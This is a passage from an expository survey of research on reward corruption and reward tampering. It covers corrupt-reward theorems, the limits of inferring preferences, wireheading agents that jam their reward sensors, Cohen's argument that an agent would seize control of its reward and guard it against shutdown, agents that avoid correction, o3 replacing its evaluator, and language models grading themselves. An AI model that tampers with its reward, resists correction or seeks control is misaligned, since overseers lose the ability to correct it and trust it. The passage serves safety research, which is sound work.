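Total inversion is an extreme case, so Everitt and colleagues tried milder ones. They assumed that the designers have made some states safe from corruption, such as those where the robot is back in the lab, and that at most *q* of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. They also assumed an easy environment, where the system can get from any state to any other and stay in any state, and where high rewards are common (for example, at least half of the risky states have a true reward of 1/2 or more). They rejected the assumption that the true and observed rewards never differ by much, because it is false in every example they give, including the boat race and the shower.

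They then compared two idealised Bayesian agents. One maximises expected observed reward. The other treats the observed reward as evidence about the true reward, much as in inverse reward design, and maximises expected true reward. Even under all these assumptions, both agents do almost as badly as possible in some classes of environment. With *n* risky states, their worst-case regret per step approaches 1 − 1/*n*.

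An example with four rooms shows why. Suppose the observed rewards are 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1, and at most two of the rooms are corrupt. After visiting all four, the second agent settles in the room it expects to be best, say the one with an observed reward of 1. But the true rewards of the first and last rooms might be swapped, so that the agent's room is worth only 1/4 and the room with the lowest observed reward is worth 1. The assumptions allow this, since only two rooms are corrupt. The agent observes nothing unusual, stays where it is, and loses 3/4 at every step. With 100 rooms it would lose 0.99. If its prior had led it to some other room, a different assignment of true rewards would have made that room a bad choice.

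Everitt and colleagues conclude that using the reward as evidence is "no magic bullet", which is a direct challenge to inverse reward design. The theorem is weaker than it may sound, though. It shows that almost any prior leaves some environment in which the agent does badly, but not that the agent does badly on average. If two corrupt rooms in a hundred were placed at random, the room it chose would usually be fine. The case for worrying about the worst case is that corrupt states are not placed at random in the known examples. They are the very states the system prefers, because a falsely high reward attracts it. (One remedy, quantilisation, has the agent pick at random among high-reward states instead of going to the top one.)

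Unlike these agents, inverse reward design also has information about which situations the designer had in mind. Alice's lawns and dirt paths partly serve the same purpose as the safe states.

### Checking a reward from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system learns the reward for a state only by being in it. The robot can learn the reward for standing in the shower only by standing there, where its sensor fails. Everitt and colleagues therefore propose *decoupled feedback*. In each state, the system receives a reward reading for a randomly chosen state, possibly a different one, or a blank reading if it can't assess that state from its current one. For example, a robot in the kitchen might ask a person there whether it should be standing in the shower.

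For this to work, corruption has to depend on where the system is when it gets the reading, not on which state the reading is about. Readings in safe states are always right or blank, and at most *q* risky states give wrong ones. If the system can also get from any state to any other, it can learn the whole true reward function in a finite expected time, provided that it can assess each state from

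- at least one state that is known to be safe, or
- more than 2*q* states.

In the second case, at most *q* of the readings are wrong and at least *q* + 1 are right. The right ones all agree, so the majority is correct. Under the same conditions, the regret per step of the agent that treats rewards as evidence falls to zero over time.

Suppose there are three rooms and at most one is corrupt, so *q* = 1 and the robot needs three readings for each room. The designer wants the robot in the kitchen, and the shower is corrupt.

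| Where the robot is | Reading for the shower | Reading for the kitchen | Reading for the hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hall | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot would get only the readings on the diagonal: 1 for the shower, 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the hall. Either all three are right or exactly one is wrong, which leaves four possible true reward functions, whereas decoupled feedback leaves only one. Without the hall, the shower and kitchen readings would contradict each other, and the robot could not tell which to believe.

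Everitt and colleagues think that two existing proposals could meet the condition in practice. In one, a person occasionally gives the system a careful evaluation, which can happen in the lab. In the other, the system learns values from stories, which can describe almost any situation from almost anywhere. Watching a person act is less reliable, because their choices mostly convey the value of nearby states. In one of the paper's examples, a robot in a certain state always sees the person choose the action that tends to keep them there. The person may like the state, or the robot may be misperceiving the action. The robot assigns misperception a lower probability, so it stays, and if it is wrong, its regret is the maximum possible.

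But decoupled feedback works only for faulty signals, not for badly chosen rewards like the one in the boat race. CoastRunners uses the same scoring rule everywhere on the course, so a reading about the lagoon taken at the starting line would be just as high, and just as wrong, as one taken in the lagoon. Everitt and colleagues say that their assumption suits faulty sensors and that mistaken human evaluations probably need a different one. Decoupled feedback also requires the corruption function to stay fixed whatever the system does.

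### Separating wants from mistakes

Checking the reward against what people do raises the same problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer who knows a person's behaviour perfectly and wants to know what the person values. A reward function and a *planner*, both unknown, produce the behaviour. The planner is the rule that turns a reward function into actions, and it contains all of the person's skill, biases and oversights.

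For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour when given that reward function. The simplest is one that produces the behaviour whatever the reward is. So the behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do with this kind of problem, favours absurd ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Suppose Alice always takes the stairs. She might want nothing and take the stairs regardless. She might be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what she does. Or she might want to do anything but what she does, and always choose the worst option available. Each of these explanations is hardly longer than a description of her behaviour, and no explanation can be much shorter than that,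 because it has to generate the behaviour.

A sensible explanation, in which Alice wants to be fit but misjudges how much the stairs help, also has to describe her biases. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to include the size of each effect. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument here is qualitative, and they present its conclusion as a conjecture.

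Armstrong and Mindermann's result about reversal is firmer. Replacing the reward in the sensible explanation with its negative, and the planner with one that treats every reward as if it were its negative, gives the same behaviour with only a slightly longer program (assuming a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short). They compare this directly to the corrupt reward problem, with the person's behaviour as a corrupted version of the ideal behaviour. They also point out that this ambiguity, unlike more familiar kinds, may remain however many situations the observer sees the person in.

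The theorem is about behaviour, so it applies to a written reward only by analogy, but the analogy is close because inverse reward design treats writing a reward as a choice. In its observation model, the probability of choosing a proxy depends on exp(β *w*·φ(*p*)) and a normalising constant, and neither changes if β and *w* both change sign. In the simplified boat race with two courses, a designer who wants to win and has β = 2 chooses the finishing proxy with probability 0.88. A designer who wants to lose and has β = −2, meaning that she tends to write the rewards that suit her worst, chooses it with the same probability. We can tell the two designers apart only by assuming that β is positive.

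That assumption is easy to accept. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, and argue that people must share some of them because they often agree about each other's aims and mistakes. But the assumption does not help with partial failures, such as when a designer overlooks circling. In those cases, assuming the designer was competent leads us to infer the wrong intention.

### What unlimited data leave open

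Even an observer with the right model of the person may be unable to determine a unique reward function. An intention is *identifiable* if the available data could, in principle, distinguish it from all alternatives. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which reward functions remain possible given unlimited data of various kinds. Two kinds of change to a reward function are especially hard to detect.

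*Potential shaping* is one way to change rewards without changing how they rank policies. It assigns each state *s* a number Φ(*s*) and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step, where γ is the discount rate, a factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole course of behaviour, the additions cancel except for −Φ(starting state), so every policy's expected total shifts by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

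Redistributing reward among the possible results of an action can also leave behavior unchanged. Suppose stepping off a path is equally likely to lead to grass or mud. A reward of 1 for each has the same average as a reward of 5 for grass and −3 for mud, so a person would behave the same way with either reward function.

| Data | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| The full policy of a perfectly rational expert | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
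| The full policy of an expert who sometimes errs, but less often when errors are costly | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| The exact total reward for every whole course of behaviour | Potential shaping that is zero at the start, and rewards for steps the system can never reach |
| Comparisons of short pieces of behaviour, with errors more likely when the pieces are close in value | Rewards for impossible steps |
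| The same comparisons without errors | Rewards for impossible steps and the scale of the reward, and in some environments more |

People's mistakes provide information that error-free comparisons don't, because how often someone chooses the worse of two options depends on how close the options are. Error-free comparisons give only the order. Skalse and colleagues note that getting this extra information requires unlimited data and errors that exactly follow the assumed formula.

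Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the system stays in its training environment, since potential shaping and redistribution don't change which policy is best there. But if the path now runs beside a swamp and stepping off it always leads to mud, one reward function gives 1 for stepping off and the other gives −3. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the data can't rule out redistribution, the expected reward could be any number wherever the transition probabilities differ from those in training. The theorem applies only when rewards can depend on where an action leads, because redistribution is impossible if they depend only on the state and the action.

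These theorems apply directly to a system that learns from the total reward for each episode, because even faithful totals don't determine the reward function. Someone who can read the written function doesn't have to infer it, but faces the same problem when inferring the intention behind it. Inverse reward design uses a candidate intention only to compare the total rewards of different behaviours in training. Potential shaping shifts all these totals by the same amount and redistribution leaves them unchanged, so a reader cannot use the written reward to distinguish between intentions that differ only in these ways.

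An obvious response is to use more than one environment. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024) had an expert walk through mazes that contained lava and three possible goals. In any one maze, the expert always went to the nearest goal, so no number of demonstrations there would reveal the other two. For each new maze, their algorithm chose the one where its current reward estimate was likely to do worst. After three mazes, it had located all three goals and most of the lava.

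By analogy, a reward a designer has tested in many different environments should be better evidence of what she wants. But the method assumes the expert is approximately rational in every maze, so it does not answer Armstrong and Mindermann's objection.

### When the model of the person is wrong

No model of human behaviour is exactly right, so it matters how much error the inference can tolerate. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out when an observer who assumes the wrong rule for how a person turns a reward function into behaviour would still infer a reward function equivalent to the true one.

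An observer who assumes that people behave perfectly has no margin for error. It is much safer to assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they are more likely to take better actions. The observer can then still find the best policy as long as the person takes the best actions more often than any others. To rank every policy correctly, the observer can safely be wrong only about β, which measures how reliable the person is. In the boat example, a higher β likewise left the order of the candidates unchanged.

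None of the standard models of behaviour is robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong account of what actions lead to. Suppose someone can have a treat worth 2 today or one worth 3 tomorrow, and counts tomorrow's rewards at half their value. Tomorrow's treat is then worth only 1.5, so the person takes today's. An observer who assumes a discount rate of 0.9 will conclude that tomorrow's treat is worth less than 2/0.9, or about 2.2, when it is really worth 3. A robot that plans with the same rate of 0.9 will then choose today's treat for the person, although tomorrow's is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Skalse and Abate were surprised by how much the discount rate matters, because researchers usually choose it somewhat arbitrarily. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this sensitivity should extend to most models of behaviour.

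The 2022 paper classifies two reward functions only as equivalent or not, so its results don't distinguish a slight error from a disastrous one. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the size of the error with a distance that is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies the same way. They conclude that even a very mild mistake about the person can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. These results also describe what can happen, and prior knowledge can rule out some of the bad cases. For instance, if we know that only one transition carries reward, the discount rate no longer affects which policy is best.

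The theorems are about behaviour, so all of this applies to written rewards only by analogy. An observer of the boat race could easily make the analogous mistake by wrongly assuming that the designer had considered circling. Skalse and Abate cite earlier work which found that this kind of error, being wrong about which options a person was choosing from, can be catastrophic.

### Means and ends

People also choose things for the sake of what comes later. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, she may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant that wrongly assumes she enjoys them will cook more vegetables when it should look for healthier ice cream. The example comes from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), which shows that even slightly confusing means with ends can lead to very bad outcomes.

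They use an environment with three states, which might describe a farm robot (the farm and the numbers are invented). Waiting is worth 0, ploughing is worth −1 and harvesting is worth 20. The robot waits 98 days on average before it can plough, ploughs for a day, harvests the next day and goes back to waiting. This cycle gives 19 over about 100 days, or 0.19 a day. The robot can also stay in the field and plough every day. Suppose the designer, knowing that ploughing leads to harvests, writes a proxy reward that gives 1 for ploughing and is otherwise correct. Under this proxy, the full cycle gives 21 over about 100 days, or 0.21 a day, while ploughing every day gives 1 a day. A robot that maximises the proxy therefore never harvests, and its true average reward is −1 a day, the worst possible.

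Marklund and colleagues consider any proxy that mixes the true reward of a state with its *value*, the reward that someone can expect to follow from being in that state. Any share of value in the mixture, however small, makes the robot plough forever if the harvest is large enough and the wait for it is long enough.

A simple bonus for a useful intermediate step, such as ploughing, can do harm because the robot receives it every day it ploughs. Potential shaping avoids this problem because, apart from the effect of discounting, it subtracts on leaving a state whatever reward it added on entering, so the robot gains nothing by staying.

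This theorem covers any proxy, so it applies directly to written rewards. Marklund and colleagues note that designers often reward means as well as ends to speed up learning. Their other results are about learned rewards. In one, people compare single steps by what they expect to follow, but the learning algorithm assumes that they consider only the immediate reward. The algorithm then learns the value of each state, plus a constant, instead of its reward. The proofs of severe failure cover only the three-state example, though Marklund and colleagues expect the same failure wherever a system can rarely reach what people want but can easily repeat a step towards it.

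DeepMind describes the points in CoastRunners as a shaping reward, which is meant to guide the boat towards finishing the race. The boat can finish a race only once but can hit the same targets again and again. We cannot tell from the score alone whether a designer who chose it wanted the targets hit for their own sake or as steps towards the finish.

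## When the system can influence its own reward

The boat in CoastRunners could collect points but could not change how many points a target was worth. Other systems can change the reward itself, much as o3 did when it replaced its evaluator. A high reward may then be evidence only that the system is good at producing high rewards.

A system built to treat reward as evidence of what people want can also tamper with its reward, even though forged evidence should be of no use to it. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) found mathematically that the most natural design for such a system tampers as readily as a reward maximiser.

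### Learning from reward instead of maximising it

In their model, an agent takes a single action, which leads to a state *s*. A person, the principal, judges the state with a utility function *u*, which gives every state its true worth and so serves as the true reward. The judgment, *u*(*s*), is the inner reward. It reaches the agent through a sensor that the agent's action may have altered, so the observed reward *r* can differ from it. The alteration works like the corruption function in the corrupt reward theorem, except that the agent can choose it.

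An ordinary reward maximiser picks the action with the highest expected *r*. Everitt and Hutter's alternative, *value reinforcement learning*, starts with a probability P(*u*) for each candidate utility function and uses the reward to update these probabilities. If the agent observes *r* in state *s*, it rules out every candidate that gives *s* some other worth and rescales the rest. This is an observation model, as in inverse reward design, but with no allowance for error. The agent then values an action by the worth of the state it leads to, as judged by what the agent will believe after seeing the reward:

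V(*a*) = Σ B(*s* | *a*) B(*r* | *s*) P(*u* | *s*, *r*) *u*(*s*).

The sum runs over all states, rewards and utility functions. B(*s* | *a*) is the probability the agent assigns to action *a* leading to state *s*, and B(*r* | *s*) is the probability it assigns to observing reward *r* in that state.

The formula seems to aim at worth and to use reward only as information. But once the agent has observed *r* in state *s*, the only candidates left are those with *u*(*s*) = *r*, so it is certain that the state is worth *r*. The part of the sum that runs over utility functions is therefore equal to *r*, and

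V(*a*) = Σ B(*s* | *a*) B(*r* | *s*) *r*.

This is the expected reward, so whatever its prior, the agent ranks its actions exactly as a reward maximiser would and tampers in the same situations.

### A chess player that loses on purpose

Everitt and Hutter illustrate the result with a chess program that can bring about either a neutral position or a loss, and can also set its reward sensor as it likes. Rewards are −1, 0 or 1. The program has two candidate utility functions, both of which give the neutral position 0. A loss is worth −1 under the first, which represents a principal who dislikes losing, and 1 under the second. The program correctly assigns the first a higher probability, 2/3, and the second 1/3.

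Suppose the program loses and jams the sensor so that it always reads 1. A reward of 1 after a loss is impossible if losses are worth −1, so the update rules that candidate out. The program then assigns probability 1 to the principal having wanted it to lose, and values the action at 1. The neutral position is worth 0 whichever candidate is right, so the program chooses to lose.

| Action | Value to the unconstrained agent | Value under the consistency constraint |
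|---|---|---|
| Neutral position, honest sensor | 0 | 0 |
| Loss, honest sensor | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Loss, sensor jammed at 1 | 1 | Forbidden |

The mistake is in the observation model. The program predicts with certainty that the jammed sensor will read 1, but then updates as if the principal had sent the 1. With a correct observation model, it would treat a jammed reading as no evidence, because the reading is equally likely under both candidates. Everitt and Hutter expect that an agent with such a model would probably not tamper. They doubt that designers could supply one in most cases, because it would have to specify how every possible state of the world affects the signal, and the designers of a neural network usually cannot tell which of its internal states represent a jammed sensor.

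### The consistency constraint

Their solution needs only two quantities, both of which the agent can already compute. B(*r* | *s*) is its prediction of the reward it will observe. P(*r* | *s*) is the total probability of the candidates under which *s* is worth *r*, which is what the agent would predict if it knew the signal was accurate. For a loss with the sensor jammed, the agent predicts *r* = 1 with probability 1, but the candidates under which a loss is worth 1 have a total probability of only 1/3, and this mismatch reveals the tampering.

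An action is *consistency preserving* if B(*r* | *s*) = P(*r* | *s*) for every reward, in every state that the action might lead to. Everitt and Hutter restrict the agent to such actions. The agent's expected belief after the reward is then the same as its belief before it:

Σ B(*r* | *s*) P(*u* | *s*, *r*) = P(*u*), summing over rewards.

They compare this to looking in a fridge. Deciding to look should not change anyone's belief about whether there is milk inside, but seeing milk should. Jamming the sensor is like holding up a picture of milk while opening the door.

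With this substitution, the value of an action becomes

V(*a*) = Σ B(*s* | *a*) P(*u*) *u*(*s*),

which no longer contains the reward. In the chess example, the neutral position is worth 0 and a loss is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the program tries not to lose. It can still learn from the reward when it arrives.

Some tampering passes the test. A sensor that always reads 0 passes in the neutral position, because the honest reading there is also 0. Everitt and Hutter add that a sensor that swaps 1 and −1 passes in their example. By their definition, however, it passes after a loss only if the two candidates are equally likely. If their probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, the swap makes a reading of 1 twice as likely as it would be with an honest sensor, so it fails. With even odds, the swap would go undetected and teach the agent the opposite of the truth. Everitt and Hutter answer that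 the agent gains nothing by such tampering, and that sensors seldom break in this way unless someone intends it.

They also ran a small simulation with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor settings (honest, inverted, always −3 and always 3). The reward maximiser always chose a state where the sensor read 3, the highest possible reward. The constrained agent chose only among permitted actions, which all had an honest sensor in most versions of the simulation. The inverted sensor usually failed the test because the prior was uneven, as the calculation above suggests.

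The guarantee covers only one action and one reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences to future work. It also needs a prior over utility functions that matches the agent's predictions wherever the sensor is accurate. They suggest calculating this prior from a few states that the designers know to be free of tampering, and in the simulation two well-chosen states were enough for ten utility functions. These states serve the same purpose as the safe states in the corrupt reward model, so the agent again relies on information it could not have learned from the reward.

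The most important restriction is that the principal's inner reward is always correct. In the model it is *defined* as the true worth of the state, which leaves no room for a designer who chooses the wrong reward. An agent with this constraint that played CoastRunners would pass every consistency check and become certain that OpenAI wanted points. The method protects the channel between the designer and the system, but the designer's own mistakes pass through it unchanged. (The problem of tampering, on the other hand, is not limited to rewards. Everitt and Hutter point out that an agent that learns from demonstrations or advice could equally alter what it sees so that the evidence favours an easier goal.)

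### The message and what it refers to

The scheme can fail because one candidate utility function values each state at whatever the sensor reads. This function fits every possible observation, with or without tampering, and an agent that came to believe it would tamper with the sensor. Everitt and Hutter hope that its prior probability is too small to matter. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) are less hopeful in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. When people send a large reward to show that they like something about the world, the agent has to work out what they liked. It may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward, and Cohen et al. write that "no observation can refute that". They describe this as a failure to separate a message from its referent, the thing it is about.

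Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always accurately measures how good the world is. A camera films the box, a program reads the number from the picture, and the agent receives it as a reward. Cohen deliberately assumes away every difficulty about what to measure, but two models of the reward still fit all of the agent's experience. In the *distal* model, the reward is the number on the box, and in the *proximal* model, it is the number the camera records.

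The agent can test the distal and proximal models by holding a card in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.4 and the card shows 0.9, the distal model predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal model predicts 0.9. The agent receives 0.9. Every experiment of this kind will favour the proximal model, because the reward always arrives through the camera. From then on, an agent that maximises reward has reason to control what the camera sees and no reason to improve the world.

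The card refutes the distal model as a prediction of the *reward*, but it does not refute the claim that the designers want the number on the box to be high, which any observer would still believe. The argument therefore depends on the agent identifying its goal with whatever best predicts its rewards. An agent that treated the reward as a message that can fail to get through could conclude that the card had blocked it, and no observation could refute that either. As with the trick deck, the hypothesis that best fits the evidence can still be wrong, and only a prior can count against it.

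In the interview, Cohen sets out the assumptions behind the argument. The agent must be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from. It must plan rationally under uncertainty, including by running an experiment when the information justifies what the agent gives up to get it. The distal model must not seem from the start far more plausible than the proximal one, and experiments to distinguish them must not require the agent to give up much. Finally, the agent must be able to gain lasting control over its reward.

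Cohen supports the assumption about hypotheses by imagining an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 tries at each. To do well, it has to guess early on what earns reward and then test its guesses. The assumption is plausible for a system that has to take on new tasks. It is less plausible for one that does a single narrow job, which may need no explicit idea of reward, as Cohen accepts. There is a separate dispute about whether training produces systems that pursue reward, even when they understand it.

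A capable agent seems likely to plan rationally, though Cohen notes that this is not inevitable, since he has designed an agent that doesn't. The longer a rational planner expects to operate, the more reason it has to experiment. As an invented example, suppose that control of the camera would add 0.5 to every later reward and that running a test would forfeit 1 unit of reward. If the agent gives the proximal model a probability of *q* and expects *n* more rewards, the expected net gain from the test is about 0.5 × *q* × *n* − 1. With five rewards to come and a *q* of one in a billion, the agent has no reason to run the test, which is roughly Cohen's example of a pointless test. With a million rewards to come, the test is worthwhile if *q* is above two in a million, so an agent that expects to operate for a long time may test a model it thinks very unlikely.

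The plausibility assumption is the part of the argument most open to challenge. Cohen thinks it fails for a chess program. A model in which winning produces reward is much simpler than one that includes the Earth, a computer on it and a process that scores the game, so the program would never give the second model significant weight. (Everitt and Hutter's chess program could jam its sensor only because they gave it that action.) But an agent that already has to understand cameras and computers for its work needs little extra to represent the proximal model.

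One of the podcast's hosts suggested putting cards in front of the camera during training and marking those rewards as false, to teach the agent that cards do not count. Cohen replied that the proximal model would still fit with a small amendment. If the designers press a button to cancel a reward, the amended model is that reward equals the number the camera sees unless somebody presses the button. He thought it worth investigating whether designers could keep adding complications until the agent ignored the proximal model altogether. This would change the agent's prior, so it is compatible with his claim that no observation can settle the question.

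Critics have pointed out that an agent might instead aim at the reward it would have received had it not interfered. This model fits the agent's experience as well as the other two do. The card does not rule it out either, because nothing on the card is about rewards that follow interference. But an agent will prefer this model only if its designers or its training have given it that preference.

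The assumption about lasting control has the least support. Cohen argues that people would soon switch off an agent that only covered the camera, so the best plan under the proximal model is to take over the world and guard the camera forever. The host objected that a system capable of this could more easily change its own code. Cohen answered that an agent that did only that could expect to be shut down the next day, but the host was not persuaded. How far an agent could get depends on its abilities and the precautions around it, and the argument from evidence implies nothing about either. The case of o3 shows that a system can tamper with its reward before it is able to take lasting control.

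### When learning becomes choosing

In all these examples, the agent's own actions help determine what it concludes about its goal. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) sets out exactly when this is a problem for agents that learn a reward function while acting on it. In its main example, a child asks either parent which career to pursue and accepts that parent's answer. Becoming a banker is easy and earns a reward of 10 if banking is the right career, while becoming a doctor earns only 1 if medicine is.

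Suppose the child knows that the parents agree but not which career they favour. Asking either parent then reveals a fact that was settled before the child asked. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *uninfluenceable*. Formally, there must be some probability of each reward function R in each possible environment μ, fixed independently of what the agent does, such that what the agent learns from its history is always

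P(R | history) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | history), summing over environments.

In other words, the agent learns about its reward only by learning about the world.

Now suppose the child knows that the mother will recommend banking and the father medicine. It can choose its career by choosing whom to ask, and it asks the mother. The process is *riggable*, because the reward function the agent can expect to end up with depends on its actions. The mother's answer is not evidence of anything, since the child already knew what she would say and there is no further fact about the right career for her answer to reveal.

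A riggable process can lead an agent to do things that are bad by every standard it is considering. Suppose asking the mother also reduces the reward by 1, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get as a doctor. Yet asking the father would have been better by 1 under both the banker's reward function and the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can cause this kind of loss under some relabelling of its reward functions, and that no unriggable process can.

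A process can be unriggable but still open to influence. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the child has an even chance of each career whichever parent it asks, so it can't push the result in a preferred direction on average. But the process isn't uninfluenceable, because the mother might say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the right career were a fact about the world that the child could learn from either parent, it would then have to be both banking and medicine, which is a contradiction.

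Such influence can do serious harm. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays in a chess game. If the coin lands heads, the agent plays white and earns a reward if white wins. If it lands tails, the agent plays black and earns a reward if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the rewards but not the sides. Each reward function still has a probability of 1/2, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses the rewards anyway, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one. Like the swapped sensor, this manipulation leaves the average belief unchanged but makes the agent learn the opposite of what it would have learned otherwise.

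Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that any unriggable process leads to the same behaviour as some uninfluenceable one if the set of possible environments is large enough. For the independent parents, though, the equivalent process has to treat the right reward as 1.5 times the banker's minus half the doctor's when both parents recommend banking, and nobody would take that to be what the parents meant.

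### Asking what would have happened

Armstrong and colleagues propose a general repair. In their example, an agent is told to maximise a reward function written in an envelope. If the function was written an hour ago, the agent cannot influence it. If the instruction refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own function. But if it refers to what the envelope *would* have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the agent again cannot influence the function. It can still put its own function in the envelope, but it learns nothing from this about what would otherwise have been there.

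The researchers tested the idea in a small grid world based on the career example. Money is one square north of the agent, a stethoscope one square south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. If the agent asks nobody, it continues to give the two reward functions equal probability. The counterfactual agent uses what it would have learned by going straight to the mother, so the researchers treated her answer as correct and judged both agents by it.

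| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Value by its own estimate | Value by the mother's answer | Value for the counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known: mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Known: both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Unknown and independent | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
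| Unknown, but the parents agree | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent already knows the answer but avoids hearing it. An agent that treated its reward function as a fact to discover would gain nothing by avoiding the answer. When the mother will say "banker", the standard agent walks over to ask her, even though it already knows the answer, because its reward function changes only when she answers.

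The comparison favours the counterfactual agent by design, since that agent's default route leads to the mother and her answer therefore counts as the truth. But the example clearly shows how an agent's own estimate of its success can diverge from any fixed standard. Outside a grid world, somebody would have to define "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process that people can modify as it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers would therefore have to get much more right in advance, even though the attraction of learning from people is that it lets them correct mistakes later.

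### Remedies for reward tampering

A standard reinforcement learning agent maximises the output of whatever reward function it will have in future, so it can gain by changing that function, much as someone told to follow whatever instructions are in a drawer can swap the instructions. The simplest remedy is to have the agent judge every plan with the reward function it has now. It then gains nothing by changing the function, like someone who has read the instructions and agreed to follow those particular ones.

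Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, compare this remedy with others in a grid world of rocks and diamonds. The user wants the agent to push diamonds into a goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The reward function becomes correct if the agent passes the user. Two switches on the floor also change whether rocks and diamonds earn or lose reward. A standard agent sets both switches to positive and collects everything.

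An agent that judges plans by its current reward function leaves the switches alone, but it may resist correction. If it foresees that passing the user will change its goal and hence its later behaviour, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Everitt and Hutter similarly warned in 2016 that an agent that always planned with its latest beliefs about utility would try to avoid learning, and in the extreme case would remove its own ability to learn. The remedy in the 2021 paper is to have the agent plan as if its current reward function will never change. It then has no reason to seek or avoid correction, and in the grid world it accepts the user's correction and gathers diamonds.

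Judging plans by the current reward function is enough when designers can write down the function they want. It helps much less when the goal is to satisfy a person, because nobody can copy a person's judgment into a program. At best, the agent has a model of that judgment and some feedback for improving the model, but the agent can influence that feedback. Everitt and colleagues consider two ways to make this learning uninfluenceable.

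In direct learning, the agent aims at the intended reward function and treats everything the user provides as information about it. In the grid world, an agent that knows the user is trustworthy goes straight to the user, learns that the user wants diamonds, and gathers them. It ignores sources it knows are unreliable. In the other method, the counterfactual one, the agent predicts how the user would have set the reward function if the agent had followed some safe routine, such as walking to the user and waiting there. It then pursues that reward function.

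| Agent | Behaviour with rocks and diamonds | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both switches to positive and collects everything | Tampers when it can |
| Current function, foreseeing changes | Avoids the user and collects rocks | Resists correction |
| Current function, ignoring changes | Accepts correction and gathers diamonds | Cannot prepare for later corrections |
| Direct learning | Consults the user and gathers diamonds | Needs a correct observation model |
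| Counterfactual | Predicts the user's correction and gathers diamonds | May ignore a real correction |

Everitt and colleagues list several conditions on these results. The reward function must be private, for instance. If other people can see it, an agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. Agents that learn from the user may also want more information than is good for the user, and the theory does not rule out forceful interrogation as a way to get it.

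Direct learning comes closest to treating reward as evidence, and it shares that idea's weakness. The agent never observes the intended reward function, so it cannot check its observation model against experience, and the designer has to supply the model. Designers commonly assume that the user is noisily rational, but a signal that the agent has tampered with may not look like a noisily rational person's choice. The agent may then misread a forged instruction or dismiss a real one as uninformative. The counterfactual method needs no such model, provided that the agent can learn how the user's corrections come about and that they work the same way in the imagined case. But the agent might disregard a real correction that the user would not have made if the agent had followed the safe routine.

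All of this concerns tampering with the reward function. An agent can use the right function and still put a card in front of the camera that supplies its input, so Everitt and colleagues treat tampering with the inputs as a separate problem. They also set aside the gaming of a badly chosen reward, so these remedies would not have made the boat leave the lagoon.

### Language models that grade themselves

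Companies increasingly use language models' assessments of their own work to train them. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) studies what happens when such an assessment becomes the reward. Its opening theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that one action always earns 1 by manipulating the measurement, and that honest work earns at most *r* on average, where *r* is below 1. With a discount factor of γ, an agent that manipulates at every step collects 1/(1 − γ), while one that first does a step of honest work collects at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ) on average. Manipulation is therefore better by at least 1 − *r* for an agent that maximises the observed reward. A model that grades itself for reward can manipulate the measurement this way, because it can always give itself a 1.

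For the experiment, they trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. An automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary served as accuracy for the last task. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and took place under one of three conditions:

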